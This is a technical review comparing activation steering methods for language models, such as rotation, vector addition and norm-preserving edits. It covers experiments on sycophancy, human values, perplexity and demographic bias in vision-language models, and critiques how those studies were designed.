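Angular Steering could make the models more sycophantic but hardly less so, and its effect didn't rise steadily with the angle. Chen and colleagues report that changing the angle had little effect in Llama and that opposing angles gave similar results in Gemma.

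Part of this may come from how the paper measured control. The concept component decreases from 0° to 180° and then increases again, so a test covering the whole circle would give a correlation near zero even if control were perfect. Spearman's correlation is a fair measure only over an arc where the component either steadily increases or steadily decreases. The result in Gemma would also be unsurprising if "opposing" means angles such as 60° and −60°, which have the same concept component.

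Chen and colleagues also tested Angular Steering under unfavorable conditions. They steered a single layer, whereas Vu and Nguyen rotate the input of almost every block. They chose the layer where the subspace used by PAS best separated sycophantic from honest examples, which may not be the best layer for rotation. They also tuned Angular Steering themselves while proposing a competing method. You and colleagues likewise tuned ITI and CAA while proposing Spherical Steering, so their favorable results for it call for similar caution.

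Chen and colleagues suggest that moving all activations to a shared target angle suits yes-or-no behaviors such as refusal better than graded ones such as sycophancy. The geometry gives this some support, because a target rotation removes differences in the activations' starting angles, which might reflect how strongly a model leans toward agreeing with the user. But a shared target still allows gradual control, because the concept component changes gradually as the target moves. In Vu and Nguyen's tests, both emotion and refusal changed gradually with the angle.

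The explanation also doesn't account for CAA's result. CAA adds a vector and so has no shared target angle, yet its effect was hardly steadier than Angular Steering's. A direction that captures sycophancy poorly would explain both failures, and Chen and colleagues argue that sycophancy has several dimensions that no single vector can capture. Comparing rotation to a target angle with rotation by an offset, in the same plane and layers, would show whether the shared angle matters.

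PAS gave the steadiest control of the five methods without preserving the norm, which is some evidence against the claim that edits should preserve it. PAS splits an activation into a part inside a subspace of 100 or 150 dimensions and a remainder, then multiplies the first by β² and the second by β. At the highest setting, β = 1.8, these factors are 3.24 and 1.8, so the activation becomes roughly two to three times as long. However, rates of honesty and sycophancy don't measure fluency, so this result is stronger evidence about controlling behavior than about keeping the text fluent.

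### Human values

In September 2026, Abootorabi and colleagues compared rotation and addition using about 26,000 contrasting pairs of answers for 20 human values, such as achievement and benevolence. They tested whether the resulting shifts matched psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite.

Instruction tuning weakened the match with the theory. In Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.20 for Spherical Steering and from 0.46 to 0.24 for CAA. A method based on sparse autoencoders had higher correlations, 0.51 before instruction tuning and 0.33 after it. Methods that learn their vectors by optimizing the model's output had correlations close to zero, but Abootorabi and colleagues found that they steered behavior about as well, so effective steering does not require a high correlation.

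The similar scores of rotation and addition are unsurprising. CAA shifts every activation along the concept direction. Spherical Steering adds some of the same direction and shrinks the original activation. Averaged over many prompts, this shrinkage is similar for all 20 values, and Abootorabi and colleagues subtract whatever the shifts have in common before comparing them. This leaves mostly the concept direction, which both methods share, so the test provides little evidence about which method applies it better.

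## Experiments that separate the norm from the angle

Adding a large steering vector lengthens an activation and rotates it by a large angle, so either change could be the reason a model breaks down. Isolating the effect of the norm requires comparing edits that give an activation the same direction but different lengths. Aparin and Gaintseva ran the most direct tests of this kind in June 2026 and found that strong steering did more damage when it kept the norm fixed than when it let the norm grow.

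### Why a fair test fixes the angle

Suppose an activation has a norm of 10 and lies at a right angle to the concept direction d. Adding a vector of length 5 along d turns the activation by 27° and raises its norm to 11.2. Adding a vector of length 20 instead turns it by 63° and raises its norm to 22.4. If the model works after the first edit but fails after the second, the larger turn and the larger norm could equally explain the failure. Rescaling the second result to a norm of 10 keeps the 63° turn, so comparing the model's behavior with and without rescaling tests the effect of the norm alone.

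Few comparisons of steering methods do this. The perplexity comparison between pseudo-rotation and ITI, for example, didn't match how far the two methods turned activations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) goes some way toward matching by making the strength of addition proportional to each activation's own norm:

h′ = h + α‖h‖d

An activation at a right angle to d then turns by arctan α, whatever its norm. This angle is 27° at α = 0.5 and 45° at α = 1, the highest strength tested. This makes α comparable across layers and models, but it still can't be matched directly to the strength used in Angular Steering, one of the paper's baselines, which is an angle within a fixed plane.

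*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) restores the original norm after addition and reports more fluent text with the same steering. But it combines the rescaling with a repetition penalty, which alone could explain the improvement. Dang and Ngo's comparison with Angular Steering doesn't test the effect of preserving the norm, because the algebra shows that both rotations preserve it. Dang and Ngo say that Angular Steering violates the norm, and they call norm preservation essential because their own rotation steered far better.

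### Six edits in the same plane

Aparin and Gaintseva compared six edits that move an activation within the plane containing the activation and the concept direction d. In the table, u is the unit vector along the part of the activation perpendicular to d, γ is a target concept score, and θ is the original angle between the activation and d.

| Edit | Result | Keeps the norm? | Same concept score for every token? |
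|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αd | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | ‖h‖ · (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖ | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | h + αd, with α chosen for each token to reach γ | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a score | ‖h‖(γd + √(1 − γ²) u) | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | ‖h‖(cos θ′ · d + sin θ′ · u), where θ′ = max(θ − Δθ, 0) | Yes | No |
| Scaled rotation | β‖h‖(γd + √(1 − γ²) u) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

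Rotation to a score is Spherical Steering without its gate. Scaled rotation applies the same rotation and then multiplies the result by β, so the experimenter can set the angle and the norm independently.

The tests used four datasets (one for truthfulness, one for toxicity and two for sentiment) and seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each edit changed the residual stream at every token, at a single layer three-quarters of the way through the model. For a given model and dataset, all the edits used the same concept direction, so a poor direction would affect them all.

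Aparin and Gaintseva measured the effect on behavior by multiple-choice accuracy for truthfulness and by the share of generated text that was positive or non-toxic for the other datasets. They measured damage by comparing perplexity with and without steering on 200 Wikipedia passages and by testing accuracy on 300 MMLU questions. They set target concept scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For edits that use one strength for all tokens, they searched for the strength at which the average score reached the target.

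### The same direction at two different norms

Rotation to a score and matched addition leave an activation pointing in exactly the same direction. To see how the results differ, take an activation with a norm of 1 that starts at a right angle to the concept, and a target score of 0.7. Rotation gives:

h′ = 0.7d + √(1 − 0.49) u ≈ 0.70d + 0.71u

The norm is still 1, but the off-concept part has shrunk to 71% of its original size. Matched addition needs α = 0.7/√0.51, or about 0.98, and gives:

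h′ ≈ 0.98d + 1.00u

This keeps all of the off-concept part and raises the norm to 1.40. Dividing the vector by 1.40 gives the rotated one.

The next table shows the same calculation for each target. The last column gives the average perplexity that Aparin and Gaintseva measured after rotation, as a multiple of the unsteered perplexity.

| Target score | Turn | Off-concept part after rotation | Norm after addition | Perplexity after rotation |
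|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 99% | 1.01 | 1.10× |
| 0.3 | 17° | 95% | 1.05 | 1.71× |
| 0.5 | 30° | 87% | 1.15 | 7.98× |
| 0.7 | 44° | 71% | 1.40 | 151.8× |

At low targets, the two edits had similar effects on every measure, as expected with such close norms. At high targets, rotation raised perplexity far more than matched addition did and usually lowered MMLU accuracy more. Their effects on behavior were about equal on average but varied between models and datasets. Both edits used the same direction, so the gap in perplexity must come from the norm, and it is the opposite of what the argument for norm preservation implies.

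### Raising the norm at a fixed angle

Aparin and Gaintseva then used scaled rotation to vary the norm in small steps. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered level, followed by the average change in the behavioral measure in percentage points.

| Target score | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Behavior, β = 1.0 | Behavior, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
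| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a score of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, while the effect on behavior varied by at most 2.5 points across all four norms. The longest activations gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 folds (runs on different splits of the data). Seven models, four datasets and two folds would make 56 runs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was more sensitive than average, with perplexity 453 times the unsteered level at the original norm and 282 times with the longer activations.

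However, none of these settings at 0.7 is usable. A model with an unsteered perplexity of 10 would reach about 1,500 at the original norm and more than 800 with the longer activations. Steering to 0.7 also changed behavior less than steering to 0.3 or 0.5, so there is little reason to steer that far.

The norm matters much less at strengths someone might use. At a target score of 0.3, steering achieved most of its effect on behavior, and perplexity was 1.71 times the unsteered level at the original norm and 1.69 times with the norm raised by 20%. Reducing the angle limits damage far better than raising the norm. Lowering the target score from 0.5 to 0.3 cut perplexity from 7.98 to 1.71 times the unsteered level and reduced the effect by 0.7 points. Raising the norm while keeping the target at 0.5 cut perplexity only to 6.21 times the unsteered level.

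### Why rescaling made little difference to addition

Addition and rescaled addition give an activation the same direction at the same α, so comparing them also isolates the effect of the norm. But the two methods produced similar perplexity and effects on behavior at every target. If a larger norm always protected a strongly steered model, ordinary addition should have done clearly better than the rescaled version.

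Rotation by a fixed angle preserves the norm, as rescaled addition does, but at high targets it raised perplexity much more for the same average concept score. Addition turns long activations less than short ones, whereas fixed-angle rotation turns them all by the same angle unless they reach the concept direction first. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that how the turning is distributed across tokens matters more here than preserving the norm.

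The extra damage may therefore come from tokens with unusually long activations. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token is the extreme case. Addition barely changes the direction of its activation, but rotation turns it as far as any other token's, which could disrupt the later tokens that attend to it.

The first token could also explain why the norm mattered in one comparison but not in the other. If it starts at a right angle to the concept, matched addition to a score of 0.7 would raise its norm by 40%, while ordinary addition would barely change it, with or without rescaling. If the benefit of a larger norm comes mainly from such tokens, rescaling ordinary addition should do little. But it isn't clear why raising the first token's norm would help. Repeating the experiments without editing the first token would show whether it is responsible.

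### More room for information, or weaker later updates

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm partly determines how much information an activation can hold. In their view, a strong rotation at a fixed norm uses so much of the activation for the concept that too little is left for the rest of the context, and a larger norm makes room for both.

At a score of 0.7, rotation shrinks the off-concept part of the activation to 71%, while addition keeps all of it. But RMSNorm cancels the difference in length, so the longer activation gives the next block no additional information.

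The only real effect of a larger norm is to reduce the weight of later blocks' updates. At β = 1.2, the updates have 83% of their usual weight, and after matched addition from a right angle to a score of 0.7, they have 71%. This suggests a different explanation: later blocks may produce harmful updates when the activation is strongly steered, and a larger norm reduces the effect of those updates.

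A weaker version of the capacity hypothesis remains possible. Perhaps the off-concept part needs to keep its usual size relative to later updates. In that case, perplexity should be lowest at the norm that restores this part to its original size. For an activation that starts at a right angle to the concept, the required scale is:

β = 1 / √(1 − γ²)

This is 1.05 at a score of 0.3, 1.15 at 0.5 and 1.40 at 0.7. It is lower for any other starting angle, because the off-concept part starts smaller.

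The results at 0.5 are a rough test, because β = 1.1 and β = 1.2 are about equally far from the restoring value of 1.15, on opposite sides. Perplexity was lower at β = 1.2, which was the best setting in 62 of the 70 folds. At 0.3, β = 1.2 is well past the restoring value but was still the best setting in 40 folds, although the differences were tiny. Damping fits these results better, because under damping a larger norm can keep helping after the off-concept part has regained its original size. Damping also fits the slight harm from a larger norm at 0.1, where activations are nearly normal and later updates are presumably useful.

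Steering at different depths would be a stronger test. If damping is the cause, the norm should matter more in earlier layers, which have more updates after them, and should have no effect after the last block. Aparin and Gaintseva steered only one layer and acknowledge that the best combination of angle and norm may vary with depth. Weakening the updates of one later block at a time would also show which blocks produce the harmful updates.

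### Changing the direction at a fixed norm and score

An activation with its original norm and the intended concept score can still degrade the model's performance if its off-concept part points in the wrong direction. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by starting from the rotated activation and turning its off-concept part toward another direction by up to 0.2 radians (about 11°), which left the norm and concept score unchanged. At the largest turns, perplexity rose by 22% to 23% and MMLU accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.4 points.

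This sideways turn raised perplexity by 15% to 21% when it was toward random directions and by 32% to 43% when it was toward principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. These averages cover only two random directions and two principal components, so the exact sizes of the increases are uncertain.

COAST searches the same set of positions, which all have the same norm and concept score, for the least harmful one. Moving either way from the position slerp chooses usually made perplexity worse, so that position was close to the best along the directions tested. This is consistent with COAST's small advantage over slerp on benchmarks.

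### Two planes at the same norm

Vu and Nguyen compared rotation in their fixed plane with rotation in the plane spanned by each activation and the concept direction. Both versions used the adaptive gate and should preserve the norm of every edited vector. The table gives the unsteered model's average and maximum perplexity on the steered text over a full circle of angles.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane, mean | Fixed plane, maximum | Activation's plane, mean | Activation's plane, maximum |
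|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 8.8 | 17.2 | 3.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 35.1 |

The maximum was lower in the fixed plane for all six models. Perplexity was also less sensitive to the angle there. In Qwen2.5-3B, a 10° step changed perplexity by an average of 0.1 in the fixed plane and 6.9 in the activation's own plane. Vu and Nguyen also saw gibberish more often when they rotated each activation in its own plane.

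Llama-3.2-3B is an exception, with a mean perplexity of 8.8 in the fixed plane and 3.7 in the activation's own plane. The lower perplexity doesn't necessarily mean better text, since repetition and compliance also lower it. In all six models, the lowest perplexity at any angle was 1.2 to 1.6 in the activation's own plane and 1.7 to 2.1 in the fixed plane, so rotating in the activation's own plane may have produced more repetition.

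If both versions kept the norm, the constant norm can't explain why only one remained stable. There is some doubt that both did, because the appendix formula for rotation in the activation's own plane gives a vector of length one instead of the activation's original length. The formula is probably shorthand, but code that followed it literally would greatly shorten the input to each block.

The comparison also doesn't show that a fixed plane is safer for turns of equal size. With a target of 180°, rotating the activation (3, 4, 12) in its own plane gives (−13, 0, 0), a turn of 103° that removes everything except the concept component. Rotating it in the fixed plane gives (−5, 0, 12), a turn of 40°. Matching the total turn would separate the effect of the plane from the effect of the edit's size.

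### A comparison in models that process images

*GGSS* (August 2026) provides the best evidence in favor of spherical steering. It aims to reduce bias in models that answer questions about images. Such a model might, for example, estimate a different salary for the same person when only their perceived race changes. The study used sets of photographs that differ only in perceived race or gender to find a subspace associated with that attribute. As the vectors that represent an image enter the language model, the method rotates each one toward a direction without the demographic component and restores its norm.

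To test whether the geometry matters, the study compared this approach with a straight-line version that subtracts the demographic component and lets the norm change. It did so with and without a gate that edits tokens more strongly when their demographic component is larger. The table gives the average change in measured bias, where a larger reduction is better. Each p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the geometry made no difference.

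| Version | Pixtral-12B | Qwen3-VL-4B | LLaVA-Mistral-7B | LLaVA-Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, no gate | −29.6% | −59.7% | −65.2% | −41.0% |
| Spherical, no gate | −56.6% | −52.8% | −75.2% | −90.1% |
| p-value | 0.031 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Straight line with gate | −18.3% | −62.4% | −67.6% | −86.1% |
| Spherical with gate | −55.3% | −59.9% | −80.2% | −90.1% |
| p-value | 0.015 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

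The spherical and straight-line versions did not clearly differ in the three models with 4 or 7 billion parameters. In Pixtral-12B, the spherical version reduced bias more in both comparisons, but the p-values of 0.031 and 0.015 are only moderate evidence because there were eight comparisons in total. The difference in side effects is more convincing, since both straight-line versions lowered Pixtral's accuracy on MMStar, a test of image understanding and reasoning, by 6.3 points. That loss is too large to attribute to chance, and it did not occur with the spherical versions.

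The gap was larger with stronger edits. At a strength of 1.0, the straight-line edit in Pixtral raised bias to about nine times its unsteered level. When the researchers rescaled the edited vectors to their original norm, 72 of the model's 80 responses were unparseable. The spherical version had neither problem in any of their runs.

The rescaled version failed in Pixtral even though rescaling preserves the norm as exactly as rotation does, which is evidence against the norm as the explanation. Rescaling caused no similar trouble in the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. It worked well there and had the lowest bias score in one test, 1.51 compared with 2.41 for rotation, though the difference was well within chance.

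The study's results for older debiasing methods also show that working on a sphere does not guarantee stability. *GGSS* adapted several of these methods to spherical geometry and restored the norm after each edit. BendVLM tries to make an image equally similar to examples from each demographic group. During race debiasing, its spherical form lowered Pixtral's MMStar accuracy from 53.6% to 6.9%, while its straight-line form lowered it to 53.0%. INLP, which repeatedly removes directions that reveal race to a classifier, lowered accuracy by 6.1 points in its spherical form and 1.5 points in its straight-line form.

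### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference is that *GGSS* didn't match the angle. Each version ran at whichever of five strengths reduced bias most on average, so the spherical and straight-line edits could have turned activations by different amounts. Without the gate, the two edits also used different subspaces. The spherical edit's subspace came from activations rescaled to the same length, and the straight-line edit's came from raw activations, where longer activations have more influence. Pixtral's results could therefore reflect a worse subspace or a larger turn instead of the change in norm.

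The straight-line edit also measures each token's demographic component relative to an average activation. If a token's activation is much shorter than that average, the edit can be very large compared with the activation. Rescaling the result would correct its length, but the activation would still be rotated too far. This could explain why the rescaled edit failed in Pixtral, although the study didn't test this explanation.

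The two studies also made edits of different sizes. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the demographic component of the median image token was 0.196 radians, so at the chosen strength of 1.5, the spherical edit would turn that token by at most 17°. Starting from a right angle, a turn of about that size gives a concept score of 0.3. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the norm barely mattered at that score and had large effects only at larger turns. The lack of a clear difference in Qwen3-VL-4B is therefore consistent with their results.

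Subtracting a component usually shortens an activation, whereas strong addition lengthens it. In the language-model experiments, shortening activations by 10% made strong steering worse, so shortening could hurt Pixtral even if a larger norm helps. But removing a component of about 0.2 from a vector of length 1 shortens it by only about 2%. If Pixtral's components are of similar size, such a small change is unlikely to explain a loss of 6.3 points.

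*GGSS* also intervened earlier, steering image tokens before they entered the language model, while Aparin and Gaintseva steered every token three-quarters of the way through. Changing the norm that early alters the weight of far more later updates, some of which may be essential for interpreting the image.

*GGSS* suggests that the advantage of spherical steering grows with model size. Its evidence is one 12-billion-parameter model, Pixtral, which also comes from a different family than the smaller models, so size may not be the reason. The language-model results don't support this trend, since the 70-billion-parameter model was more sensitive than average to strong rotation at a fixed norm. Running scaled rotation on Pixtral with the same subspace and angle at every norm would show whether the norm contributed to Pixtral's results.
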